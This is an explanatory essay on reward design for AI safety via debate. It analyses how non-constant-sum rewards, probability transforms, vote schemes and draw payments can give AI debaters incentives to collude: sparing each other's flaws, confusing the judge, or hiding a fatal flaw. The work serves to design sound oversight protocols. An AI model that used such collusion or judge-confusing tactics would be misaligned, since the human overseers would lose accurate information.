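# Reward designs for AI debate: judge probabilities, partial credit and payoffs both debaters can raise

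## The debate game and why the sum of the rewards matters

AI safety via debate is an experimental method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who is a person or a model that imitates one. The judge's verdict determines each debater's reward in training. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for reliable feedback on the work of systems that know more than their supervisors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

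AI debate is meant to address a limit of ordinary human feedback. A person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise a good one, so human approval is enough to train a robot to do backflips. But an answer to a hard question may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and training on approval then rewards answers that only look right. A second system, rewarded for finding flaws, could point out what the person misses. Its criticisms may also be flawed, so the first system gets to reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point that the human judge can settle alone.

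### The game of 2018

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Each debater maximises its chance of winning, so one gains only what the other loses. Training uses self-play, with one model, or copies of it, playing both sides. After training, the system can skip the debate and give its opening answer.

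Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, and each debater raises its point because it hurts the other. The debate follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments. That line is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if a debater with a stronger objection would have used it.

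The reward is meant to ensure that each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. In another of their examples, only the debaters can see a photograph, and each may reveal one pixel of it to the judge. If Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob does not use his pixel to refute her, the judge can infer that she told the truth. The inference holds only if Bob would gain by refuting her. If his reward is higher when her claim stands, the judge can conclude nothing from his failure to refute it.

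Whether the winning answers are true depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question and tested it in a small experiment. A classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit beforehand, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The experimenters assigned the two roles and used a search program to find good moves, without training any debaters. The result therefore supports the idea that honesty can have an advantage under a win-or-lose reward, but it doesn't show how the behaviour of trained debaters would change under a different reward.

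In the proposal itself, nobody assigns the roles, so both debaters can defend the true answer or the same false one. If both defend the false answer, either could gain under the zero-sum reward by switching to the truth, provided the judge can follow the argument.

### What a constant sum guarantees

Let p be the verdict probability, which is the probability that debater A is right, either stated by the judge or estimated from repeated votes. Debater B's probability is 1 − p. If each debater's reward is its own probability, the two rewards always add up to 1. A game is constant-sum if the rewards always add up to the same total, and zero-sum if that total is 0.

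In this example, both debaters' answers contain a flaw, and A's is less serious. Each debater can attack by pointing out the other's flaw or spare the other by keeping quiet. The numbers below are invented, and each cell gives A's reward and then B's.

| | B attacks | B spares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A attacks** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| **A spares** | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one if players may choose randomly among their moves. Here the only equilibrium is for both to attack. If B attacks, A gets 0.6 by attacking and 0.2 by sparing B. If B spares A, A gets 0.9 by attacking and 0.5 by sparing B. B also does better by attacking, whatever A does. When both attack, the judge hears about both flaws and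 correctly leans towards A.

The minimax value is the highest reward that a player of such a game can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. A can guarantee at least 0.6 by attacking but only 0.2 by sparing, so A's minimax value is 0.6. B's is 0.4. These are also the equilibrium rewards. Von Neumann showed in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a single minimax value, which is also the reward in equilibrium. Daskalakis (2017), in *The Minimax Theorem*, derives this result from linear programming, which also gives an efficient way to compute the equilibrium.

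Equilibria of a constant-sum game are also interchangeable, meaning that if there are several, each player can take its strategy from any of them and the result is still an equilibrium. We can see why by following A's reward around the four cells of a constant-sum table in which the top-left and bottom-right cells are both equilibria.

- From top left to top right it cannot fall, or B would have gained by moving there.
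- From top right to bottom right it cannot fall, or A would do better by leaving the bottom-right equilibrium.
- From bottom right to bottom left it cannot fall, again because B would have moved.
- From bottom left back to top left it cannot fall, again because A would have moved.

Because the payoff never falls and returns to its starting value, it must stay constant, so all four cells have the same payoffs and are equilibria. In *Zero Sum Games*, Rubinstein (2005) uses the minimax value to prove the same result for strictly competitive games of any size.

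This matters for debate because nobody chooses which equilibrium training will find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, count a debate protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Their formal game keeps the zero-sum reward, with V for one debater and −V for the other. A designer has less to check when every equilibrium gives the same rewards, although the answers may still differ or be false. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use this property to reduce the choice of answers to a table, with one value for the argument that follows each pair of answers.

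The same paper gives an example of a zero-sum debate that fails. In its toy model, each debater can reveal N facts, and the question is whether N + 1 particular facts all hold. If they do, the debater who denies it reveals irrelevant facts, the honest debater runs out of turns before revealing all N + 1, and the judge can end up completely wrong even though both debaters played optimally. A constant sum keeps the debaters opposed, but it cannot make up for a judge who sees too little or whose mistakes a debater has learned to exploit.

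Adding a fixed amount to either debater's reward changes nothing in this analysis. A debater finds its best reply by comparing its own rewards for different choices while the opponent's behaviour stays the same, so the fixed amount cancels. Paying p and 1 − p is therefore the same game as paying p − ½ and ½ − p, which is zero-sum. Multiplying one debater's reward by a positive number also has no effect. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) examines the general folk theorem, which Luce and Raiffa relied on in 1957, that if two players always rank outcomes in opposite order, suitable shifts and rescalings turn their game into a zero-sum one. If A receives p and B receives 2(1 − p), the sum is 2 − p, which varies, yet the debaters are as opposed as before. Any such rescaling must be undone before the sum is informative.

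When the sum still varies after that, the guarantees above no longer hold in general. One of Nash's examples gives both players 1 if their choices match and −10 each if they do not. Either way of matching is an equilibrium, but if the players follow different equilibria, both get −10. Equilibria may also have different payoffs, and a player may get more at an equilibrium than it could secure against a hostile opponent. Repetition also becomes a problem. Irving and colleagues argue that debaters who remember earlier debates have no reason to play differently, but this argument depends on the game being zero-sum, since only then is it guaranteed that no equilibrium of the repeated game improves on treating each round separately.

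### The competitive part and the common-interest part

Any pair of rewards splits into a part over which the debaters compete and a part that they share:

(uA, uB) = ((uA − uB)/2, (uB − uA)/2) + ((uA + uB)/2, (uA + uB)/2)

The first bracket on the right is a zero-sum game. The second pays both players the same amount, half the sum of the two rewards. The split comes from Kalai and Kalai's 2011 working paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, a version of which appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. They suspect that others knew of the split earlier, but they had found no published statement of it. Their companion article, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), adds that the split is unique.

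The companion article works through a game between two hot-dog vendors who choose between a beach and an airport. Each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, and together they make $400 if both go there. They would make $680 if the vendor with the smaller profit per customer went to the airport. The common-interest part shows the loss from competing, since it assigns each vendor 200 in the first outcome and 340 in the second. The vendor who goes to the airport would earn $80 instead of $100, and so would need compensation from the other. Kalai and Kalai assume that players can make such payments, but debaters in a single debate cannot.

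For rewards of p and 1 − p, the common-interest part is ½ in every cell, so the debaters cannot both gain by changing the outcome. Kovařík and Carey's toy model shows what can happen when the sum of the rewards varies. A debater in the model loses reward in proportion to the distance between its answer and the judge's final belief, and gains reward in proportion to the opponent's distance. Kovařík and Carey added the gain to make the game zero-sum. Without it, the common-interest part would be minus the average of the two distances. That part is highest when both answers match the judge's final belief, whether or not the belief is true. Two debaters could then settle on one wrong answer, reveal only facts that favour it, and lose almost nothing. Adding the gain removes the common-interest part and doubles the competitive part.

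### Three ways of cooperating, one of them empty

If each debater in the table also receives a bonus b whenever neither flaw comes to light, the competitive part of the payoffs stays the same in every cell. The common-interest part rises from ½ to ½ + b in the cell where neither debater reveals the other's flaw, and stays at ½ in the other three. The size of b determines what kind of cooperation is possible.

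| Bonus b | Rewards if both attack | Rewards if both spare | Best reply to a sparing opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | attack |
| 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7 | attack |
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 | spare |

Without a bonus, any change that raises one debater's reward lowers the other's by the same amount, so no pattern of play can make both better off.

At b = 0.2 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both debaters would earn more if neither attacked than if both did, but each earns the most by attacking an opponent who doesn't attack back (0.9 for A, 0.8 for B). Attacking is the better move whatever the opponent does, so in a single debate between independent players the judge hears about both flaws. If the debaters' choices are linked, for instance by repeated play, they may be able to earn more by not attacking each other, and the judge would then hear about neither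 flaw.

At b = 0.5, sparing is each debater's best reply to being spared, so neither needs to trust the other or resist a temptation to attack. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, both debaters choose at random and earn 0.84 and 0.64 on average. The equilibria are no longer interchangeable, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts and how it proceeds.

Debaters can share an interest that their best replies don't reveal. Suppose a debater gets the 0.2 whenever its opponent spares it, whatever it does itself. It can't influence its own bonus, so its best replies are exactly those of the original table. Moulin and Vial (1978) called games of this kind strategically zero-sum. Yet each debater now gets 0.7 when both spare each other, so the dilemma returns. Refinements of Kalai and Kalai's split, such as the one in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal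 Form Games* (2016), separate out these non-strategic rewards. This is useful for finding equilibria, but an analysis of debate still has to count the rewards because the debaters could gain them by cooperating.

In the cases with a bonus, the judge also becomes less accurate when the debaters spare each other, with the probability on A's better answer dropping from 0.6 to 0.5. Behaviour that raises both debaters' rewards while the judge becomes less accurate is collusion, even if the debaters neither agreed to it nor intended it. Irving and colleagues saw this danger in an amendment to their own proposal that sounds natural: rewarding both debaters when both are honest. Nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so the debaters could earn the reward with statements that are consistent with each other but all false.

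Kovařík and Carey warn more generally that without zero-sum rewards, debaters gain incentives to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy, as in "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". One of their two examples is a positive reward for both debaters if both answers seem good, which is the bonus b. The other is a negative reward for both when a debate is inconclusive, which gives them a shared interest in a decisive verdict, whoever wins.

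Their paper gives the warning in one short paragraph, without a theorem or experiment to support it, but the table supports much of it. A bonus of only 0.05 is enough to let both debaters do better than the 0.6 and 0.4 they get from mutual attack. If they spare each other in three debates out of four and A alone attacks in the fourth, A averages about 0.64 and B about 0.44. Sparing each other every time would give A only 0.55, which is less than A gets from mutual attack. The warning is too broad in one respect. If b is negative, so that both debaters lose reward when neither flaw comes to light, the sum varies just as much, but no pattern of play gives both of them more than mutual attack. A varying common-interest part is dangerous when it is higher in outcomes where the debaters have spared each other or misled the judge.

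## Turning the judge's probability into a reward

To train the debaters, the designer has to convert the judge's verdict probability into a reward. If p is the judge's probability that A is right, and the same rule f applies to both debaters, A receives f(p) and B receives f(1 − p). The rule should be increasing, so that a debater receives more when the judge leans further its way. The simplest choice is f(p) = p. A logarithmic rule is also natural because many training methods already use logarithms, and both quadratic and logarithmic rules are standard ways to score forecasters. All of these rules reward a debater for convincing the judge, but some also give the two debaters a shared interest in keeping the judge undecided, even if the designer adds no separate bonus.

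### The condition for a constant sum

The two rewards have a constant sum if there is a number c such that

f(p) + f(1 − p) = c for every p.

Setting p = ½ gives c = 2f(½), and rearranging gives

f(p) − f(½) = f(½) − f(1 − p).

A debater must therefore gain as much when the judge's probability rises from ½ to p as it loses when that probability falls from ½ to 1 − p. If reward is plotted against probability, the curve looks the same after a half-turn about its midpoint. The designer can choose any increasing curve for probabilities above ½, and the condition then determines the curve below ½.

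| Rule f(p) | Sum of the two rewards | Sum at p = 0.5 | Sum at p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ln p | ln(p(1 − p)) | −1.39 | −2.41 |
| 1 − (1 − p)² | 1 + 2p(1 − p) | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| p² | 1 − 2p(1 − p) | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Only the linear and log-odds rules meet the condition. When the judge is undecided, the sum reaches its maximum under ln p and 1 − (1 − p)², and its minimum under p².

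The variation comes from the term p(1 − p). The rule 1 − (1 − p)² equals p + p(1 − p), and p² equals p − p(1 − p). The term is the same for both debaters, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves it unchanged. It is ¼ when the judge is at 0.5 and zero when the judge is certain, so the first rule gives both debaters a bonus when the judge is undecided, and the second gives both an equal penalty. In Kalai and Kalai's split, the linear rule and both quadratic rules have the same competitive part, p − ½.

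A designer can remove the shared part by subtracting the opponent's reward from each debater's own. For ln p, this gives ln p − ln(1 − p), the log-odds. For either quadratic rule, it gives 2p − 1, the linear reward rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

### Joint gains under uncertainty

If the outcomes are certain, any increasing f sets the debaters against each other. Any rise in p, such as from 0.5 to 0.6, raises A's reward and lowers B's, because B's probability is 1 − p. In the earlier game of attacking and sparing, 1 − (1 − p)² turns A's possible rewards of 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 into 0.84, 0.99, 0.36 and 0.75, and attacking remains the better move whatever B does. A designer who checked only cases with certain outcomes would find nothing wrong with the rule.

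But the questions and the opponent's arguments vary during training, and the judge may give different verdicts on the same arguments. Training raises the average reward across this variation, and the average of f(p) can differ from f applied to the average p.

A judge might end at a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, depending on which debater has the better case, or might stay at 0.5 because the debaters have confused the judge. By symmetry, both debaters have the same expected reward in each situation.

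| Rule f(p) | Judge ends at 0.9 or 0.1 | Judge stays at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| log-odds | 0 | 0 |
| ln p | −1.20 | −0.69 |
| 1 − (1 − p)² | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| p² | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Under the linear rule and the log-odds, the debaters cannot both gain. The curves of ln p and 1 − (1 − p)² are concave, meaning they bend downwards, so the average of two points on either curve lies below it. Under these rewards, both debaters do better with the confused judge. This fits the definition of collusion, since both rewards rise while the judge loses information.

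Because p² is convex, both debaters earn more on average when the judge ends near certainty. This incentive is useful if the judge becomes certain for good reasons, but the reward is the same for bad ones. Two debaters who have no idea of the answer could let a striking but irrelevant detail decide the debate. If the judge then ends at 1 or 0 at random, each debater earns 0.5 on average, twice the 0.25 they would earn by leaving the judge at 0.5.

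In self-play, the model may learn a habit that it uses on both sides, such as muddying the argument until the judge's probability is 0.5. Suppose that without the habit, the judge would give a debater 0.1 in debates it loses and 0.9 in debates it wins. Under 1 − (1 − p)², the habit raises the debater's reward from 0.19 to 0.75 in the first case and lowers it from 0.99 to 0.75 in the second, a gain of 0.56 against a loss of 0.24. Under the linear rule, the gain and the loss are both 0.4, so the habit doesn't change the average reward. Under p², the gain is 0.24 and the loss is 0.56, so the habit lowers the average reward.

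Joint gains depend on the curvature of the sum of the two debaters' rewards, and the curvature of f alone is only a rough guide to them. The log-odds curve is concave below ½ and convex above it, so a debater that is ahead benefits from risk. For example, a gamble that moves the judge from 0.9 to either 0.81 or 0.99 with equal chance raises A's expected reward by 0.83. It lowers B's by the same amount, so there is no joint gain, because the sum of the two log-odds rewards is constant.

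We can see the same thing by plotting A's reward along one axis and B's along the other. Under a constant-sum rule, all outcomes lie on a straight line that slopes downwards. The essay *zero sum is a misnomer* takes this line to be what "zero-sum" really means, because rescaling either player's rewards can change the slope but the line stays straight and still slopes downwards. A gamble between two outcomes on the line has an average result that is also on the line. Under a concave rule, the outcomes form a curve that bulges outwards, so the average result of a gamble falls inside the curve, and some guaranteed outcome is better for both debaters. Under a convex rule, the curve bends inwards, and a gamble can be better for both debaters than a guaranteed outcome.

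### The theorem on strictly competitive games

Could a rule fail the constant-sum condition and still keep the debaters fully opposed, as happens when someone merely rescales one player's rewards? Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, prove a theorem that rules this out for debaters paid by the same f. They call a two-player game strictly competitive if any change in the players' mixed strategies, which are random choices among moves, either leaves both expected payoffs the same or raises one and lowers the other. In every such game, they show, the payoffs satisfy

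uB = k − λuA, for some constant k and some λ > 0.

The game is therefore a rescaled zero-sum game. Aumann asserted this in 1987 without proof, and Adler and colleagues knew of no proof before their own.

To see what the theorem implies for f, suppose that a debate game with rewards f(p) and f(1 − p) is strictly competitive. Then f(1 − p) = k − λf(p) for every p that the debate can produce. If the debaters can swap sides, the judge can also end at 1 − p, so f(p) = k − λf(1 − p). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

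f(1 − p) − f(p) = λ(f(1 − p) − f(p)).

An increasing f gives different rewards at p and 1 − p unless p = ½, so λ must be 1. The first equation then becomes f(p) + f(1 − p) = k, which is the constant-sum condition. So if the same increasing function rewards both debaters, the game is strictly competitive only if their rewards have a constant sum.

The rule 1 − (1 − p)² shows why it isn't enough for the debaters to have opposite preferences when the outcomes involve no chance. A receives 0.75 if the judge stays at 0.5, and also averages 0.75 if the judge ends at 1 three times in four and at 0 otherwise, so A is indifferent between the two. B receives 0.75 in the first case but averages only 0.25 in the second. If the gamble were slightly worse for A, both debaters would prefer that the judge stay at 0.5. One of the two proofs by Adler and colleagues uses this kind of comparison. They rescale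 both players' payoffs to the same range and find the outcome where the payoffs are furthest from perfect opposition. They then build a random mixture of outcomes that A values exactly as much as that outcome, and show that B cannot also be indifferent unless the departure from perfect opposition is zero.

Their assumption covers only strategies that the two players randomise independently, so a rule without a constant sum creates some joint gain even for debaters who cannot coordinate their random choices.

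In 1953, Raiffa used a weaker definition of strict competition that considers only unmixed strategies. Adler and colleagues set it aside as uninteresting, but it is relevant to debate because every increasing f satisfies it whenever the debaters' strategies fully determine p. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* also notes that players with opposed preferences over unmixed strategies do not always have opposed preferences over mixed ones. It extends the theorem beyond finite sets of moves, which helps with debates because the set of possible arguments has no natural limit.

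The theorem has two limits here. First, it constrains f only at probabilities that occur. If a judge always ends at 0.9 or 0.1, the rewards always add up to f(0.9) + f(0.1), whatever f is. Second, when a game is not strictly competitive, the debaters could replace some pair of strategies with another that benefits one of them without hurting the other, but the replaced pair need not be the equilibrium. In the game of attacking and sparing, for instance, mutual attack is still the equilibrium under 1 − (1 − p)², and no other pattern of play gives both debaters more.

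### Constant-sum rewards can favour different arguments

The constant-sum condition leaves half of the curve free, and the choice of that half affects what debaters learn to do. Under f(p) = p, moving the judge from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.10 to the reward, and moving the judge from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.04. Under the log-odds, the same changes add 0.41 and 1.65. The linear reward therefore encourages debaters to work on judges who are still undecided, while the log-odds reward gives them more to gain from a judge who is already almost convinced.

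The two rules can also rank two arguments differently. Suppose a safe argument always moves the judge's probability to 0.6, while a risky one moves it to 0.99 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The linear reward averages 0.60 for the safe argument and 0.545 for the risky one. The log-odds reward averages 0.41 for the safe argument and 1.20 for the risky one. Although both games are constant-sum, a debater would learn to choose the safe argument under the linear reward and the risky one under log-odds.

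The log-odds also have no upper limit. A debater that moves the judge from 0.95 to 0.9999 earns 6.27 under the log-odds and about 0.05 under the linear rule. Few debates can justify that much certainty, so much of this reward would probably go to debaters that had found a weakness in the judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared several of these rules in training. The debaters, versions of a small language model, argued about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted. The training method compares two speeches that defend the same answer. It turns their rewards, r₀ and r₁, into a target probability of preferring the first speech, σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)). The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ sets how strongly the difference in rewards affects the target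 probability.

With the linear reward and γ = 7, the value used in the main debate runs, a speech that brings the judge to 0.6 gets a preference of 0.67 over one that leaves the judge at 0.5. A speech that brings the judge to 0.99 gets a preference of 0.57 over one that brings the judge to 0.95. With the log-odds reward and γ = 1, these preferences are 0.60 and 0.84, so the second is now the stronger one.

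Arnesen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples, one of which is wrong. They write that the log-odds reward treats confidences of 0.9 against 0.1 the same as 0.99 against 0.9, but their formula with γ = 1 gives a preference of 0.988 in the first case and 0.917 in the second. Their example for the linear reward is correct, since 0.8 against 0.7 counts the same as 0.2 against 0.1.

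After one round of training with each rule, the debaters trained on the linear reward did slightly better than the others. Against them, debaters trained on the log-odds won 42% of the time and those trained on ln p won 41%. These two groups won 71% and 67% of the time, respectively, against debaters trained only on which speech was better, a clear advantage. These win rates measure how well debaters learned to win under each rule. Arnesen and colleagues did not report how accurate the judge was under each rule, so the comparison isn't evidence about joint gains.

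The design would also have hidden part of the problem with ln p. The training method averages the judge's confidence over the sampled continuations of a speech before taking the logarithm, so the speech with the higher average confidence is always preferred, and the rule changes only the strength of the preference. That strength is still uneven under ln p. With γ = 1, a speech that muddies a losing debate and raises the confidence from 0.1 to 0.5 gets a preference of 0.83, while a speech that makes a winning case clearly and raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 gets only 0.64. The log-odds give 0.90 in both cases.

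### Stated confidence, single votes, majorities and averages

The designer also has to decide how to get p from the judge, who can state a confidence or vote for a winner once or several times. To compare these methods, assume that the judge votes for A with probability p on each independent try, and states p when asked for a confidence. The table shows A's reward when p = 0.6. A coin toss settles tied votes.

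| Reward for A | Expected value | Standard deviation | Sum of the two rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| One vote, paid 1 or 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Average of 8 votes | 0.60 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Majority of 8 votes, paid 1 or 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1 |

A reward based on a single vote has the right expected value but is very noisy. The noise doesn't change which strategy earns more on average, so the equilibria are the same as with a stated confidence, but it makes a better argument harder to distinguish from a lucky vote during training. If p is the probability that the judge votes for a debater, averaging n votes reduces the variance from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p)/n without changing the expected value, but requires running the judge n times.

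A majority vote changes the expected reward. It turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.71 and 0.9 into 0.997, so it works like another rule f, with an S-shaped curve. The rule is constant-sum, because A wins the majority exactly when B loses it. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.21, while moving it from 0.95 to 0.99 earns about 0.0002. With the log-odds, the second move earns more. Under a majority vote, a debater that has nearly won therefore has little reason to push the judge towards extreme certainty or to answer the doubts that remain.

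Votes also affect rules that lack a constant sum. If the designer applies 1 − (1 − p)² to a single vote, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, just as under the linear rule. If the designer applies it to the average of n votes, the expected sum is

1 + 2p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n).

With one vote, the debaters get no shared bonus for an undecided judge. With eight votes and p = 0.5, the bonus is 0.44, close to the 0.50 they would get if the judge stated a confidence instead. A designer who adds votes to reduce noise therefore also restores the debaters' shared interest in an undecided judge.

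Logarithmic rules have a different problem with votes, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. At p = 0.6, B gets none of the eight votes in about 1.7% of debates, so the designer has to set a minimum vote share. For the log-odds, a minimum of 0.01 and a matching maximum of 0.99 keep the two debaters' rewards summing to zero.

A judge's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. Arnesen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as a judge and found that it was overconfident when they asked it to write out probabilities. They trained it further on human judgments of debates and then used the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names as the next word, which were better calibrated.

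The game stays constant-sum even when the judge is badly calibrated, because B receives 1 − p however wrong p is. Averaging eight votes from one model evens out the chance variation between them but keeps any error the model makes every time, so it does little to correct bad calibration.

### The rewards that debate research has used

Most reward formulas in this line of work are linear in p. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies debates about long computations, in which debater A claims a result and B disputes it. The judge is a verifier that outputs 1 if it accepts A's claim and 0 otherwise. A's expected payoff is the probability of acceptance, and B's is one minus that probability. The paper calls this game zero-sum, although the payoffs as written sum to 1.

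In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for uncertain human judgments, an honest A with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 whatever B does. Because the two payoffs sum to 1, B's expected payoff is at most 2/5. When the claim is false, the same bounds hold with the roles reversed. They note that repeating the protocol and taking the majority outcome widens the gap between these bounds. By the calculation above, seven independent repetitions would raise 0.6 to 0.71.

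Researchers at New York University and the AI company Anthropic have trained debaters on the judge's confidence. In an example from a talk on their programme, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge is 75% confident in A, so A gets a small positive reward and B a small negative one. The talk gives no formula, and the signs alone don't show whether the rewards have a constant sum. The rule p − ½ would give 0.25 and −0.25, and the log-odds would give 1.10 and −1.10. But ln p + ln 2 would give 0.41 and −0.69, and its sum varies. In experiments with its language model Claude 2, Anthropic used the log-odds. Each debater's reward for the verdict was the judge model's raw score, or logit, for that debater's answer minus the logit for the other answer. This difference equals the log-odds, so these rewards add up to 0.

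A varying sum would matter in this programme because its judges are meant to stay at 50–50 unless a debater has fully made its case, even if one debater argued much better. Under either constant-sum rule, an unresolved debate gives each debater the midpoint reward, and the two have no shared reason to leave the question unresolved. Under ln p + ln 2, both would do better on average by leaving questions unresolved.

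In their main experiments, Arnesen and colleagues use the linear rule, under which a speech earns the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. The two sides' confidences add up to 1, so the rewards for a finished debate do too. Of the alternatives they tried, log-odds gives rewards that sum to zero, and ln p is the only one whose sum varies.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, obtain p from votes. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, a proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic argues against the solution, and a weaker model judges each exchange eight times. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is 1 − r, so if the proposer wins six of the eight votes, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. Kenton and colleagues correctly describe this as constant-sum rather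 than strictly zero-sum, since the two vote-based rewards always add up to 1. They also deduct reward for overlong critiques and badly formatted answers. The opponent does not receive the deducted amount, so these deductions bring the total below 1.

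## Draws, inconclusive verdicts and points for each statement

A judge may be unable to tell who won even after hearing the whole debate. A judge who states a probability can then answer 0.5, but a judge who votes for a winner needs the option to declare a draw, and the designer has to choose the reward for a draw. Suppose a debater gets 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and d for a draw. The two debaters' rewards add up to 1 when one of them wins and to 2d in a draw, so the sum is constant only if d = 0.5.

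The value of d also determines who gains from confusing the judge. Suppose A would win with probability w if the judge reached a clear verdict. A prefers a draw if d is greater than w, and B prefers one if d is greater than 1 − w.

| Draw pays each debater | A would win 55% of clear verdicts | A would win 80% of clear verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | neither gains from a draw | neither gains from a draw |
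| 0.5 | B gains | B gains |
| 0.6 | both gain | B gains |
| 0.9 | both gain | both gain |

When a draw splits the reward evenly, the debater who is behind still has a reason to confuse the judge, because it would rather draw than lose. But its opponent loses exactly what it gains, and so has a reason to clear up the confusion. If a draw pays each debater 0.6, neither has a reason to clear up confusion in a close debate. If a draw pays nothing, even a debater who is far behind does better to let the judge decide, which is one reason to treat an inconclusive debate as a loss for both sides.

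### Hiding a flaw to avoid a draw

Vojtěch Kovařík, who had warned with Carey in 2019 against rewards that are not zero-sum, argued against this rule in 2020. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) quotes the argument in full before reaching the opposite conclusion. Kovařík considered the same two changes as in the earlier paper: a penalty for both debaters when a debate is inconclusive, and a reward for both when both propose a good solution. He thought either change would probably make discussions between people more productive, but would very likely break debate as a safety method. His numerical example is about the penalty.

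In Kovařík's example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Kovařík doesn't give the starting chance or say how the two percentages combine. On one reading, the debater wins with probability 0.50 if it keeps quiet. If it objects, it has a 10% chance of confusing the judge and otherwise wins with probability 0.55.

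| | Debater who sees the flaw | Opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps quiet | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Objects, and a draw pays 0.5 each | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| Objects, and both lose in a draw | 0.495 | 0.405 |
| Objects, and a draw pays 0.6 each | 0.555 | 0.465 |

If the debaters split the points evenly when the judge is confused, objecting is worth 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, so the debater objects. If both lose instead, the last term disappears and objecting is worth 0.495. Keeping quiet is then slightly better for the debater and much better for the opponent, but the judge never hears about a fatal flaw. This is collusion, although the debater keeps quiet for its own benefit and helps its opponent only as a side effect.

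The result depends on how likely the objection is to confuse the judge. Call that probability x. When both debaters lose in a draw, objecting pays if

0.55(1 − x) > 0.50,

which means that x must be below 1/11, or about 9.1%. Kovařík's 10% is only just above the threshold. More generally, if the debater wins with probability w when it keeps quiet and with probability w + g when it objects and the judge follows, objecting pays if

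(1 − x)(w + g) + xd > w.

The next table gives the highest chance of confusion at which objecting is still worthwhile, if the objection adds 0.05 to the chance of winning.

| Chance of winning without objecting | Both lose in a draw | Draw pays 0.5 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 20% | no limit |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | no limit |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 14.3% |

When both debaters lose in a draw, a debater who is ahead has the most to lose from confusion and so hides the most. Even when a draw is split evenly, which makes the game constant-sum, a debater with an 80% chance of winning will keep quiet about a flaw if explaining it would confuse the judge more than one time in seven (bottom right cell). The opponent loses exactly what the debater gains by staying silent, so the two don't share an interest in hiding the flaw, but the judge still misses it.

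In Kovařík's example, a draw can pay less than 0.5 and still give a debater reason to raise the objection. The payment must exceed 0.05 if the chance of confusion is 10%, 0.30 if it is 20%, and 0.45 if it is 50%. A designer who knew how confusing each objection would be could set the payment below 0.5 and still discourage trailing debaters from making the argument confusing. In practice, the chance of confusion varies between objections, and perhaps only the debaters can estimate it well.

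Setting d above 0.5 creates the opposite problem. At d = 0.6, objecting is worth 0.555 in the example, and part of that value comes from the judge's confusion. If the debater could make the same objection so obscure that it always confused the judge, both debaters would get 0.6. In self-play, the model's reward averages 0.5 over the two sides when every debate ends in a clear verdict, however one-sided the debates are. Confusing the judge in every debate would raise that average to 0.6.

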